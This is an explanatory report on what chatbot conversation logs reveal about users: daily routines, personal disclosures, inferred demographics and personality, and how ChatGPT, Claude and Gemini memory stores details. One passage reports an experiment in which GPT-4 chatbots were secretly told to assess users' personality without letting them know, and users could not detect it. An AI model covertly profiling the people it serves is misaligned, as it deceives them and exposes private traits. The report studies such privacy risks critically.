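The chatbot studies so far describe groups of users rather than individuals. In Yan and colleagues' collection of shared conversations, ChatGPT and Grok use is lowest between 2 and 6 a.m. ChatGPT use peaks at around 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., and Grok's pattern is similar but slightly flatter. The researchers adjusted the timestamps to users' local time, but they don't explain how they determined the time zones. They also couldn't follow one person through a week, because the collection doesn't distinguish individual users of either chatbot. It does distinguish Perplexity users, but its Perplexity conversations have no message times.

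Microsoft's Copilot study comes closer to inferring a routine. Costa-Gomes and colleagues could pick out the weekdays in August 2025 by comparing the daily rankings of programming and games, but they had about 144,000 conversations a day.

Suppose that programming makes up 6% of chats on weekdays and 4% at weekends (the percentages are invented). A sample of 144,000 chats from each day would contain about 8,640 programming chats on a weekday and 5,760 on a Saturday, a difference far larger than chance could produce. One person who starts five chats a day would average 0.3 programming chats on a weekday and 0.2 on a Saturday, so most of their weekdays and Saturdays would contain none.

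The population pattern might not exist in any individual. Each user may program during the week and play games at the weekend, but the same rankings would appear if one group of users only programmed and stayed away at weekends while another group asked about games every day. The gamers would then have no weekly rhythm. Aledavood, Lehmann and Saramäki warn against the ecological fallacy of assuming that a system's overall pattern holds for its individual users.

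The mix of topics also changes only slightly over the day. In *Health Check*, Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah analysed more than half a million health conversations with Copilot from January 2026. Emotions and wellbeing made up 3.4% of them in the morning and daytime, 4.3% in the evening and 5.2% at night. The increase is interesting for a health service, but about 95% of the health conversations at night were still about something else.

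Population estimates work because they pool data from many people. Scheffler and Kyba (2021), in *Measuring Social Jetlag in Twitter Data*, used almost 1.5 million observations from over 200,000 Twitter users to estimate that people wake between one and just over two hours later on Sundays than on weekdays, depending on the season. That is about seven observations per user, far too few to estimate any one person's waking time. Zhou, Constantinides and colleagues (2023), in *How Circadian Rhythms Extracted from Social Media Relate to Physical Activity*, compared cities rather than individuals and report an R² of 0.765 between social media rhythms and the amount people sleep.

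### A test on one day of phone logs

*LogToPersona* (Alajrami, Bohdal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can recover individual routines, though from phone logs rather than chatbot conversations. A language model wrote a 24-hour log for each of 1,600 invented people, including app launches, typed text, notifications, calls and locations. Nine models then read 500 of the logs and filled in a profile of each person with eight categories. One category, daily patterns, covers sleep schedule, weekday and weekend routines, and hobbies.

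With the full logs, the models' average scores ranged from 69.3 to 77.3 out of 100. When the researchers deleted a random half of the entries, the scores fell by 0.7 to 7.7 points. These averages cover all eight categories, and the researchers give no separate score for daily patterns. Free-text answers earn partial credit if they are similar in meaning to the right answer, so a score of 77 doesn't mean that 77% of the details were correct. There is no baseline from a model that guesses a typical profile without seeing a log.

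The sleep schedule required little inference because the instructions for writing the logs called for entries stating when the person fell asleep, got up and fell asleep again. The sample entry for getting up also gives the total sleep in minutes. A model can extract the times directly from these entries, but a chatbot log contains no such entries. Alajrami and colleagues also caution that generated logs may match their invented owners more closely than real logs match real people.

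The logs contain too little information to show a weekly routine. Each covers a single day, with an 80% chance of a weekday, so when a model was asked to describe both the weekday and weekend routines, at least one description was a guess.

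## What users state about their lives in ordinary requests

The time of a message can show that someone was awake at 6:10 a.m. The text may add that they had just taken a tablet and wanted to know how soon they could drink coffee. Users supply such details because the answer depends on them, as in these four invented requests:

| Request | What the user states | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm on nights until Thursday. What can I cook that keeps for three days?" | Night shifts this week | Whether they always work nights |
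| "Tell my manager I can't do 3 p.m. on Tuesdays because I pick up my daughter." | A school run every Tuesday | Who collects her on other days |
| "I take my thyroid tablet at 6. How soon can I have coffee?" | A regular medicine and an early start | Whether they get up then at weekends |
| "My train to work takes 50 minutes. Suggest a podcast of that length." | The length of a commute | The route, the hour and the days |

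None of these users set out to describe their day. The chatbot just couldn't have written the email without knowing about Tuesdays.

If a user mentions working night shifts one week, a reader can also correct an estimate based on message times. A gap in the log from 9 a.m. to 4 p.m. that week, for example, may be sleep. But what users write can also mislead, because people ask on behalf of a parent, paste in a colleague's email or write fiction in the first person.

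### Disclosures in donated histories

Zaman and Garimella used Llama 3.3, a language model that researchers can run on their own computers, to count statements of personal information in the full set of donated ChatGPT histories from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In the November 2026 version of their paper, they report that it found personal information in 428,865 of 1,242,109 user messages, or 34.5%. They then tested what a model could infer without such statements.

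The model gave each of these messages one of twenty labels. The labeling scheme comes from *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026), a study of 62,090 ChatGPT chats collected from 668 people, about 93 each. The participants were from the United States and the United Kingdom, according to *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026).

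The twenty types seem to come from a survey by Zufferey, Abdelwahab Gaballah and colleagues (2025), in *AI is from the devil*. They listed the kinds of personal data named in recent research and in examples from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, then merged related ones, leaving four groups of five. The table gives each type's share of the messages that Zaman and Garimella's model flagged. The grouping follows the order of the labels in their instructions to the model.

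| Group | Share of flagged messages |
|---|---|
| Identifiers and general information | Location and mobility 11.0%; ethnicity and citizenship 2.4%; personal identifiers 2.0%; account credentials 1.9%; criminal records 0.4% |
| Lifestyle and health | Lifestyle and habits 18.7%; physical health 3.9%; recreational consumption 1.8%; sexual and dating activities 1.7%; mental health 1.4% |
| Personal characteristics and emotions | Mental state, personality and mood 11.6%; physical traits 2.0%; age 1.5%; gender 0.3%; sexual orientation 0.1% |
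| Standard of living and opinions | Job and education 25.1%; wealth and salary 5.9%; family life and relationships 4.0%; religion 3.0%; political views 1.5% |

Lifestyle and habits make up about 6.5% of all messages, or roughly one in 15. Job and education make up about one in 12, and location and mobility one in 26. People often mention a course, a job or something they do regularly, but they rarely state their age or gender.

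This fits the survey by Zufferey and colleagues, in which chatbot users reported that they rarely shared identifiers or credentials but often shared details of their lifestyle, health, living standards and opinions. The questions were about how often users shared each kind of information when it was relevant, so the answers can't be used to work out what share of messages contain it.

The mix varies between countries. Location and mobility made up 19.1% of the flagged messages from Nigeria and 6.6% of those from Brazil. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella say that a script removed names and email addresses in the donor's browser before upload, and a later account of the same donation project says that software also replaced place names with placeholders. A flagged message may therefore show that someone mentioned where they live without showing where that is.

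The "lifestyle and habits" label also covers more than daily routines. One of Zaman and Garimella's examples is a donor's remark about blocking advertisements and trackers in Firefox. Each message gets only one label, so some routines appear under other labels. One donor, who drank milk tea early in the morning, asked why they then felt short of oxygen every day, and that message was labeled physical health. Another donor's message, which said they were awake and wanted to get up but were frozen with fear, was labeled mental state.

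### When the first disclosure comes

Half of the donors made their first flagged disclosure within the first 14% of their messages. The mean position of the first disclosure was 24.3% of the way through, and a distinct group disclosed something at the very start. After that, disclosures continued at a nearly even rate. The first half of a donor's history contained an average of 52.2% of their flagged messages, so someone who obtained only the second half would still have almost half of them.

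The 14% is hard to reconcile with the 34.5%. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) reports a median of 427 messages per donor for what appear to be the same 1,057 donors as in Zaman and Garimella's inference test. At that median, 14% of a donor's history is about 60 messages. If a third of all messages contained personal information and were scattered at random, the first would typically appear within the first three messages.

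Disclosures may cluster in certain donors or conversations, and the two figures may also rest on different definitions. Zaman and Garimella say they found the first disclosure with the filter for stated demographics from their inference test, and such statements are much rarer than mentions of work or habits. They say they then applied the twenty labels to the messages this filter had flagged, but it should not have flagged the remark about Firefox. If the 14% does come from this narrower filter, the first mention of a job or a habit probably comes much earlier.

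### Messages, conversations and health details

The rate also depends on what researchers count. Zaman and Hoque used the same language model and found health information in about 21% of 179,057 conversations. In Zaman and Garimella's audit, physical and mental health together account for 1.8% of all messages.

Part of the gap comes from counting whole conversations. They contained six user messages on average, and a single health detail in any message was enough for the conversation to count. The definition is also broader. In about 40% of the health conversations, the main disclosure was the user's age, gender or occupation, given as background to a health or fitness question. For example, a retired 68-year-old woman who asked for gentle exercises would count.

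Another quarter or so, about 5.4% of all conversations, concerned diet, exercise, sleep or supplements. These topics are closer to daily routines than the general "lifestyle and habits" label is. Zaman and Hoque don't report sleep separately, so their figures can't show how many users told ChatGPT when they went to bed.

### Conversations that users chose to share

The first large counts used public collections of conversations. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) examined 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, one per internet address. A commercial detector found names, organisations, web addresses or other identifying details in more than 70% of the users' queries. But many of the names belonged to characters in stories, and the detector mistook some code for web addresses. OpenAI's GPT-4 assigned 8.7% of the conversations to the topic "hobbies and habits".

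*Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026) covers far more conversations, from three chatbots. The researchers collected them in August 2025 from share links that users had created and that search engines had indexed or web archives had saved. Their software searched the users' messages for private data and found at least one "privacy issue" in 8.1% of the conversations.

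| Chatbot | Conversations analysed | With a privacy issue | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 87,035 | 6,135 | 7.0% |
| Gemini | 10,736 | 1,051 | 9.8% |
| Copilot | 2,571 | 945 | 36.8% |
| Total | 100,342 | 8,131 | 8.1% |

ChatGPT supplied 87% of the sample, so the overall rate mostly reflects ChatGPT. That rate is also much lower than Zaman and Garimella's 34.5%, even though a whole conversation offers more chances for disclosure than a single message.

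One reason is that Mollaeefar and colleagues looked for a narrower range of information. Their twelve categories include contact details, official identity numbers, health, finances and passwords, but none covers habits, so an evening class or a regular bedtime would not count. Their description of location data mentions commutes between home and work, but the software mostly found addresses, with 3,429 address detections compared with 3,485 location issues in the main breakdown.

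As with *SHARECHAT*, users had chosen what to share and probably held back their most private conversations. Mireshghallah and colleagues saw signs of this in ShareGPT, an earlier collection of user-shared conversations. It contained much more explanation, fact-finding and programming than WildChat.

Mollaeefar and colleagues therefore regard their rate as a lower bound for chatbot conversations in general. That is plausible, but shared conversations could also contain more personal details than usual. Someone who shares a job application with a friend, for example, has picked a conversation full of such details, perhaps without realising that a search engine could find it. Single shared conversations also can't show whether the same fact came up again a month later.

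The study also looked at 2,036 long conversations, each with more than about 15,000 characters of user text. 20% had a privacy issue, and 60% of the disclosures came in the last quarter of the conversation. Users may become more trusting as they go on, but the researchers point out that a task may also require specific details later. Disclosures can still be spread evenly across a user's whole history, because it contains many conversations, each with its own final quarter.

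### How far to trust the labels

All of these studies relied on software to label the text, usually a language model, and they checked its work in very different ways:

| Study | What the model labelled | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| Zaman and Garimella | Personal information in messages | One author checked 100 samples; no accuracy published for these labels |
| Zaman and Hoque | Health information in conversations | Two authors checked 200 cases; 94% correct |
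| Mollaeefar and colleagues | Private data in shared conversations | Three experts checked 200 conversations; precision 0.83, recall 0.69 |
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | Sensitive topics in WildChat | 20 positive labels checked per topic; 87% correct on average |

The 34.5% figure has the weakest support. Zaman and Garimella used their checks to choose between four language models, and published accuracy figures only for guesses of age, gender and country. They also instructed the model to assume that whatever a user asks about concerns that user, unless the user clearly says otherwise. Under this rule, a bank clerk who asks how a customer should repay a loan could appear to be disclosing their own finances. The model could label a message as containing no disclosure, and did so for a riddle whose narrator is a bird, a fruit and a person. But the rule still makes the model more likely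 to find a disclosure, so the true share of messages that state a fact about the user is probably lower.

Zaman and Hoque's 94% suggests that the labels the model assigned were mostly right. However, they could see the model's explanations when they judged its answers, which makes it easier to agree. They also drew their sample from across the health categories, so the check provides little evidence about health details the model missed. The check in *Trust No Bot* has the same gap because it covered only conversations that GPT-4 had already assigned to a topic.

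Mollaeefar and colleagues had experts review 200 conversations to check for cases the model had missed. The experts saw a privacy issue in 100 of them. The model flagged 69 of those 100 and wrongly flagged 14 others. The 31 it missed were 26% of the 117 conversations it didn't flag. If those 117 are typical of all the unflagged conversations, about 31% of the shared conversations had an issue, rather than 8.1%. This estimate is rough because the experts didn't all agree on 30 of the 200 conversations.

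The model flagged twice as many locations as the experts did, often because someone had merely named a city. It also missed many job titles and employers, though a person's employer usually reveals more about their weekly routine than the name of a city does.

### From a passing mention to a routine

None of the four studies counted how often the same fact recurred in one person's log, so their rates measure how much personal material the logs contain but not how much of it describes a routine.

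A single message can reveal a weekly routine. A parent who says they can't attend meetings at 3 p.m. on Tuesdays has stated one, and a chatbot with memory might save it. Someone who mentions working nights this week has described only that week. Statements also go out of date as school terms end and people change jobs, so a message from March about a person's Tuesdays is poor evidence of their schedule in October.

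If a user mentions only single events, such as having to leave for the school gates, the logs show a routine only when similar events recur on different days. Five mentions of the same afternoon in one conversation count as one. Even mentions on different days can mislead. Suppose a parent collects a child every weekday but tells the chatbot about it on only five random weekdays over several months. There is about a one in ten chance that all five fall on the same one or two days of the week, which would make it look as if someone else collected the child on the other days. With eight mentions, the chance drops below 1%.

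Most logs probably don't mention any single habit that often. At the average rate in Zaman and Garimella's audit, a donor with 427 messages would have about 28 on lifestyle and habits, on topics as different as browser settings and breakfast. A reader would therefore learn more about most people's routines from the few messages that state a routine directly than from counting passing mentions.

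## What can be inferred when the user has not said it

Zaman and Garimella count about two thirds of the messages in the donated histories as containing no personal statement, such as requests for a spreadsheet formula, a cheaper flight or a politer way to say no. These messages can still narrow down who wrote them, because people of different ages and in different places ask about different things and use different words.

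In the first test of this kind, *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues had four language models guess personal details about Reddit users from their posts. GPT-4 was the most accurate, at 84.6%, according to Tech.co's *AI Chatbots Already Know Everything About You, Like It or Not*. One user never named a city, but the model placed them in Melbourne because they mentioned a "hook turn", a right turn that drivers there make from the left lane. Any local could have worked that out, but now a program could do it for huge numbers of people at little cost.

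The 84.6% figure doesn't apply to chatbot logs, though. People on Reddit write for other people, often about their own lives, while much of a chatbot log consists of tasks.

### A test on 1,057 ChatGPT histories

Zaman and Garimella ran the closest equivalent on real chatbot logs. The 1,057 people who donated their chat histories lived in India (456), Nigeria (206), Brazil (205) and Pakistan (190). The researchers removed the messages in which donors described their own age, gender or background, then gave Llama 3.3 the first 5% of each history, the first 10%, and so on up to the whole. At each of the 20 steps, the model wrote two or three sentences of reasoning before guessing the donor's country, gender and age. It could name any country, but it had to choose between two genders and four age brackets.

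These are the weighted F1 scores for the full histories, beside the two baselines:

| Attribute | Always the most common answer | XGBoost | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The scores come from the November 2026 revision of the paper. Summaries of the first version, from May, give higher ones.

The researchers trained XGBoost on other donors whose country, gender and age they already knew, using features such as word frequencies, sentence length, punctuation and topics. Llama 3.3 was given no such examples, but it still predicted country and gender much better than XGBoost did, and age barely better.

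The model guessed the gender of 804 donors correctly, while always guessing "male" would have been right for 697. It put 550 donors in the correct age bracket, compared with 424 for always guessing 25 to 34, but it was still wrong about the age of almost half of the donors.

Most of the gain came very early in the histories:

| Share of history read | Country | Gender | Age bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
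| 5% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| 25% | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

Zaman and Hoque report a median of 427 messages per donor. For a donor with that many, the first 5% is about 21 messages, or three or four conversations. Deleting the rest would therefore hide little about the donor's gender.

Zaman and Garimella also calculated how much of a user's history the model needed before it settled on the right answer. For gender, the median was 5% for men and 20% for women. But 5% was the smallest amount they tested, so a program that always answered "male" would also have a median of 5% for men. The difference therefore doesn't show that men reveal their gender sooner.

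The age guesses were also unstable. The model chose the right bracket for 52% of donors after reading 60% of each donor's history, 43% after 65% and 53% after 70%. A few more messages shouldn't make the ages of a tenth of the donors harder to guess and then easier again. Unusable answers counted as errors, which may explain part of the dip.

A stronger model would probably do better. Before the main test, Zaman and Garimella tried four open models on 100 guesses for each attribute. The smallest model was right about gender 62% of the time and age 38% of the time, while the largest, Llama 3.3, was right 76% and 51% of the time. By 2026, Llama 3.3 was well behind the best commercial models, though the researchers point out that commercial models might refuse to make such guesses.

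### Place names and language

The model may have scored high on country because it read the country in the log rather than inferring it. The filter's instructions covered statements such as "As an Indian" but didn't mention places, so a question about trains from Lahore would probably have stayed in the log.

Zaman and Garimella also refer to a second filter, software that recognises named entities such as people and places, but they describe its use inconsistently. In the discussion, they say they applied it before the inference test. In describing their methods, they mention it only for counting disclosures, and only in English text. According to a later account of the donation project, placeholders replaced the place names. It's therefore unclear how many place names the model saw, and some of the 0.86 may come from reading them. Even a thorough place-name filter would miss clues such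 as prices in naira or the name of a national exam.

Language accounts for another part of the score. Brazil was the only Portuguese-speaking country in the sample, so the model never had to tell a Brazilian from someone in Portugal or Angola. If all the Brazilian donors wrote in Portuguese and nobody else did, guessing Brazil for everyone who wrote in Portuguese and India for everyone else would score 0.49, nearly as much as XGBoost. Llama 3.3 scored far higher, so it must also have told many Indians, Nigerians and Pakistanis apart.

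Portuguese grammar can also reveal gender. A tired woman writes "estou cansada", while a tired man writes "estou cansado". Neither message states the writer's gender outright, as the filter's examples do ("I am a man", "As a mother"), so the filter could easily have let such messages through.

A user's country helps in reconstructing their daily routine mostly because it gives the time zone. India, Nigeria and Pakistan each have a single time zone, so an analyst who correctly guessed one of them could convert message times to local time without assuming that the user sleeps at normal hours.

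### Whom the model got wrong

The overall scores conceal large differences between groups:

| Group | Donors | Correct with the full history |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 697 | 89% |
| Women | 360 | 50% |
| Aged 18–24 | 389 | 69% |
| Aged 25–34 | 424 | 51% |
| Aged 35–44 | 185 | 35% |
| Aged 45 or over | 59 | 0% |
| India | 456 | 95% |
| Brazil | 205 | 81% |
| Nigeria | 206 | 75% |
| Pakistan | 190 | 53% |

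The model correctly identified 181 of the 360 women as women, misidentified 165 as men and gave no usable answer for the other 14. It misidentified only 56 of the 697 men as women.

When the model answered "male", it was right 79% of the time. But 66% of the donors were men, so this was only 13 percentage points better than guessing "male" without reading any logs. The answer "female" was right 76% of the time, 42 points above the 34% of donors who were women, but the model gave it for only half of the women.

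To find out why the model erred, Zaman and Garimella went through 600 of its explanations. Four associations kept coming up:

- Linux, software engineering and finance suggested a man.
- Advanced technical skill suggested someone in the United States or Britain.
- Fluent English without local words or currency suggested an American.
- Modern software suggested a young person, even when the user was over 45 and asking about 3D modelling.

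A language model's explanation of its answer doesn't always give the real cause, though these explanations do fit the errors. The instructions may also have contributed. The only worked example in the gender instructions had the answer "Male", and the example for age ended in "18–24". Such examples can bias a model's answers, and repeating the test with different ones would show whether they did here.

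The model got the country wrong for roughly a quarter of the Nigerians (51 people) and half of the Pakistanis (89). Zaman and Garimella write that it took all of these people for Americans or Britons, but it named the United States or Britain for only 113 donors in the whole sample, so at least 27 of the 140 must have received some other answer. The model's precision for India implies that it wrongly placed about 60 donors there, many of whom may have been Pakistanis.

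Even so, the model wrongly placed about one donor in nine in the United States or Britain. In a sample with many Americans, the same tendency would often be right, so the overall score might be higher even if the model were no more accurate for Pakistanis.

Longer histories didn't always help. The model correctly placed 94% of the Brazilians after reading a quarter of their histories, but only 81% after reading all of them. This drop is hard to explain if Portuguese was the main clue.

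### Exposure and misreading

These guesses can harm people by revealing what they haven't disclosed or by misidentifying them, depending on how closely they fit the patterns the model relies on. If a young man in India asks ChatGPT about Linux, the model may identify his gender and country from his first 20 or so messages, although he has stated neither. If a woman in Karachi asks the same questions, the same analysis might label her as a man in the United States.

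She has kept her gender and country private, in a sense, but anyone who relies on the profile will treat her as someone else. Zaman and Garimella mention that companies could use such guesses to allocate credit, jobs and housing. The mistake would also distort an estimate of her routine. If she starts chatting at 7 a.m. in winter, an analyst using New York time would place the first message of her day at 9 p.m.

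According to Zaman and Garimella, these errors should not be dismissed as noise, because they keep falling on the same people, such as women in technical jobs and older users of new software. If a stereotype causes one analysis to misread a woman, the next will probably misread her too, whereas a random error would be unlikely to recur.

A more accurate model would reduce the misreading but expose more people. Letting the model answer "can't tell" might help more. The instructions required it to give a gender and an age bracket every time, but didn't require it to state how sure it was. Every answer, right or wrong, came with a fluent justification, so readers had no good way to tell which answers were right.

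### Search and video histories of the same people

Companies have drawn conclusions from search and viewing histories for much longer than from chatbot logs. To compare these sources, Zaman and Garimella used the 212 Indian donors who had also supplied their Google searches, YouTube searches and lists of watched YouTube videos. They gave Llama 3.3 each kind of history separately and had it guess age and gender, as before, as well as religion, education, monthly income and vote in India's 2024 general election.

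| Attribute | ChatGPT | Google searches | YouTube searches | YouTube videos watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age bracket | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Education | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Vote | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Gender | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Monthly income | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

ChatGPT histories gave the best results for age, education and vote, while Google searches did better for gender, religion and income. Some of these differences are tiny. For gender, the difference is about three of the 38 women, whom the model recognised as women from their searches but not from their chats. The difference for age is larger, as the model put about 117 donors in the right bracket using ChatGPT histories and about 95 using Google searches. It did not correctly place any of the 18 donors aged 45 or over, whichever source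 it used.

The comparison lacks baselines, which matters most for religion. About four in five Indians are Hindu. If the same was true of the donors, always guessing "Hindu" would score 0.71, the same as the score from the ChatGPT histories. The YouTube searches probably do contain evidence of religion, because people searched for prayers, rituals and scripture, including how to perform the Muslim prayer.

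Income was difficult to infer from any of the sources. Well-paid people also searched for directions and help with their children's schoolwork, so the model tended to place them in a middle bracket. Students and people on low incomes looked up expensive goods and professional certificates out of curiosity or hope, and the model sometimes classified them as high earners.

The ChatGPT histories in this test had already been filtered to remove messages that state a user's age, gender or religion. People seldom type such statements into a search box, so the filter probably removed more from the ChatGPT histories than from the search histories. A provider with the complete log would also have those statements.

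### Personality from ordinary chats

A guess about someone's personality is harder to check than one about their gender or country, because the accepted answer is itself a questionnaire score. Psychologists usually measure the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability (or its opposite, neuroticism).

Cögendez and colleagues tried to predict such scores from the ChatGPT logs of their 668 participants, who also filled in a personality questionnaire. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model for classifying text, to assign each trait one of three levels. It did better than chance in only some cases.

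The most prominent result is for extraversion, which the model predicted from chats about relationships and personal reflection with 44% higher accuracy than the baseline. This gain is relative, so if each level of extraversion had a third of the participants, the baseline would be right 33% of the time and the model 48%.

Desmarais gives 61% as the highest accuracy for any trait, so even at its best the model was wrong about nearly four people in ten. If that figure is for extraversion, the baseline was about 42%.

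News reports disagree about which traits the model inferred best. Desmarais names agreeableness and emotional stability, while RBC-Ukraine's *Your ChatGPT conversations may expose your personality, researchers warn* (2026) names extraversion and neuroticism. They may differ because ranking traits by accuracy alone gives a different order than ranking them by improvement over a baseline. If 55% of people have a middling score for some trait, a model can reach 55% accuracy by giving everyone that answer, so 61% would be a modest improvement.

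RBC-Ukraine reports that chats about religion helped to reveal conscientiousness, and chats about relationships helped to reveal extraversion. These links are plausible, but with five traits and many subjects, a few pairs would appear predictive by chance. Accuracy also rose with the length of the chat history, according to Desmarais, so the heaviest users are the easiest to profile.

The researchers consider the risk fairly small for any one person but serious at large scale. For example, someone trying to reach extraverts might pick 1,000 people whom the model has labelled as such. If the label is right 48% of the time, the group would contain 480 extraverts, compared with about 333 in a random group of the same size. That could be worthwhile for a political campaign, even though the label is a poor guide to any particular person.

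### Chatbots that ask personal questions

How much a log reveals about personality also depends on what the chatbot does. Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, randomly assigned 566 Americans to chatbots with different hidden instructions. All the chatbots ran on GPT-4, and each participant sent 15 messages. GPT-4 then estimated each person's Big Five scores from the transcript, and the researchers compared the estimates with scores from a 60-item questionnaire. The last column squares the average correlation, which gives the rough share of the variation in questionnaire scores that the estimates account for.

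| The chatbot's instructions | Average correlation | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the user's personality without letting them know | 0.443 | About 20% |
| Get to know the user | 0.218 | About 5% |
| Be a helpful assistant | 0.117 | About 1% |

The assistant most closely resembles ordinary ChatGPT use, and its transcripts revealed almost nothing about most people's personalities. For one trait, the correlation was practically zero. But fifteen messages are far fewer than a real history contains, so these figures probably understate what someone could learn from months of chats.

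Peters and colleagues also varied the participants' instructions. They told some to chat as if meeting someone for the first time and let others use the chatbot however they liked. The instructions had no clear effect on accuracy, and the chatbot's questions mattered much more.

Participants rated the chatbot that was secretly assessing them about as natural and pleasant as the one that was just getting to know them, and rated both higher than the plain assistant. A user would therefore have trouble noticing such an assessment from the conversation alone.

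Results from other kinds of text fall between these. Peters and Matz (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimate the same traits from Facebook posts and found an average correlation of 0.29. The models had no special training for the task, but they did about as well as earlier programs built for it.

In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues used commercial models to score people's personalities from short pieces of free writing. The scores agreed with people's own ratings about as well as ratings by someone who knows them usually do. However, the University of Michigan's *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell* notes that the study did not directly compare the models with friends or relatives, or check for differences by age, gender or race.

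These models could evidently infer personality from text in which people talk about themselves. In everyday chatbot use, the limit is more likely the content of the requests than the models' ability, since a question about a spreadsheet contains little evidence of the user's personality.

A newer experiment used direct questions from the start. Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, had 33 people hold 20 short conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model. The correlations between the resulting personality scores and those from a standard questionnaire ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. With only 33 people, a correlation of 0.38 is compatible with a true value from about 0.04 to 0.64, so the study can't show that newer models do better than GPT-4 did.

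Matšenas and colleagues preferred questions about concrete behaviour, such as "How do you typically spend your Saturday morning?", to questions about character. They expected people to answer vaguely if asked how they like to spend their free time. An answer to the Saturday question may reveal something about the user's personality, but it also describes their weekend routine in their own words, so nobody has to infer it.

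## What a chatbot remembers and what several conversations reveal together

If someone tells a chatbot how they spend their Saturday mornings, a chatbot with memory can use that information long after the conversation ends. It can also combine facts that the person mentioned months apart and for unrelated reasons, and so can anyone who has the full log.

### How chatbots remember in late 2026

ChatGPT's original memory, which OpenAI launched in April 2024, works one message at a time. For example, a user might write, "I teach on Tuesday evenings, so give me dinners I can cook in 15 minutes."

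1. The model judges that the detail could be useful later.
2. It sends a short note to the "bio" tool, such as "User teaches on Tuesday evenings".
3. In a later chat, ChatGPT adds the saved notes to the text that the model reads before it answers.
4. The user asks for an exercise plan, and the plan leaves Tuesday evening free.

OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the company's move away from this method. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that reviews many past chats and selects what to remember. In June 2026 it began introducing a new memory built on that process, which keeps a summary of the user instead of a list of notes. A saved note usually needed a strong cue, such as "remember that I'm travelling in July". The background process can also capture details that come up naturally over many conversations, as routines tend to.

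The new memory also updates its notes as time passes. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT saves a note that the user is going to Singapore in July and later changes it to say that the user went there in July 2026. This keeps the chatbot from recommending restaurants in the wrong country, but it also creates a dated record of the user's travels. In one demonstration, a user asks only for takeaway food that is still available that night, and ChatGPT starts with places near the user's home in California.

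According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, memory can draw on past chats, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT searches these sources only when the context seems likely to help with a reply. Users can read and correct the memory summary, but it may not include everything that ChatGPT can use. Some users can also switch back to the older list of saved notes. If a user deletes a chat, any saved note from it remains until the user deletes that too. Temporary chats add nothing to memory, though they can use existing memory.

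Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, used to summarise conversations after they ended, but since August 2026 it has added topics to memory during the chat, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. It keeps these topics in short files that users can read, edit and delete. By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive subjects such as health, ethnicity, religion and politics, and it never stores government identity numbers, criminal history or immigration status. Working hours and a weekly class aren't among the listed subjects, so Claude would presumably save them like any other useful detail. Users can also ask Claude to search their earlier conversations, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Anthropic turns memory on by default for personal plans.

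In August 2025, Google added a setting that lets Gemini use past chats and turned it on by default (9to5Google, 2025). Gemini can now also use information from other Google services that users choose to connect, which Google says include Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, Search, Maps, Shopping and YouTube history. Gemini's voice mode can also use past chats and some connected apps, according to *Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info* (9to5Google, 2026). A calendar shows the time of a weekly class, so a chatbot that can read it doesn't need to infer the class from questions about early dinners.

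### What ChatGPT wrote down about its users

Dash and colleagues studied ChatGPT's saved notes in the donated histories of 80 people, most of them in Europe and the United States. They found 2,050 notes from 65 of the donors, about 32 each. To check whether users had asked for these notes, the researchers searched the messages that triggered them for words such as "remember", "save" and "note that". Only 84 messages contained such a request, so ChatGPT had saved the other 96% of the notes without a detected request.

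The word search could miss requests phrased differently. The trigger words the researchers list are English, while 48 of the donors lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. The search could also count "save" in a question about money as a request. But a larger audit had a similar result. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, used GPT-5 to label 12,112 notes from 766 donors in several countries and found signs of a request in only 0.6% of them.

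In Dash and colleagues' sample, 28% of the notes contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7% contained data from its specially protected categories, most often health. Among donors who had any notes, 91% had at least one containing personal data. The 28% may be too low in a strict legal sense, because the GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, which could include every note in a named account. It is more useful as a rough estimate of the share of notes with details such as a name, job or social background.

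Even this rough count is uncertain. OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned the labels, and two of the researchers checked 100 English notes by hand. Across the two legal categories, they agreed with each other 88% of the time and with the model 74% of the time. Agreement can be high by chance when most notes don't belong to a category. If 28% of notes really contain personal data and 7% contain specially protected data, a program that always answered "no" would be right 72% of the time for the first category and 93% for the second. That averages 82.5%, which is higher than the model's 74%.

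The estimate could also be too high or too low. If the model was wrong about personal data in 26% of the notes, the true share would be 2% if every mistake was a false alarm and 54% if every mistake was a miss. Both extremes are unlikely, but we can't tell from the check where the true share falls between them.

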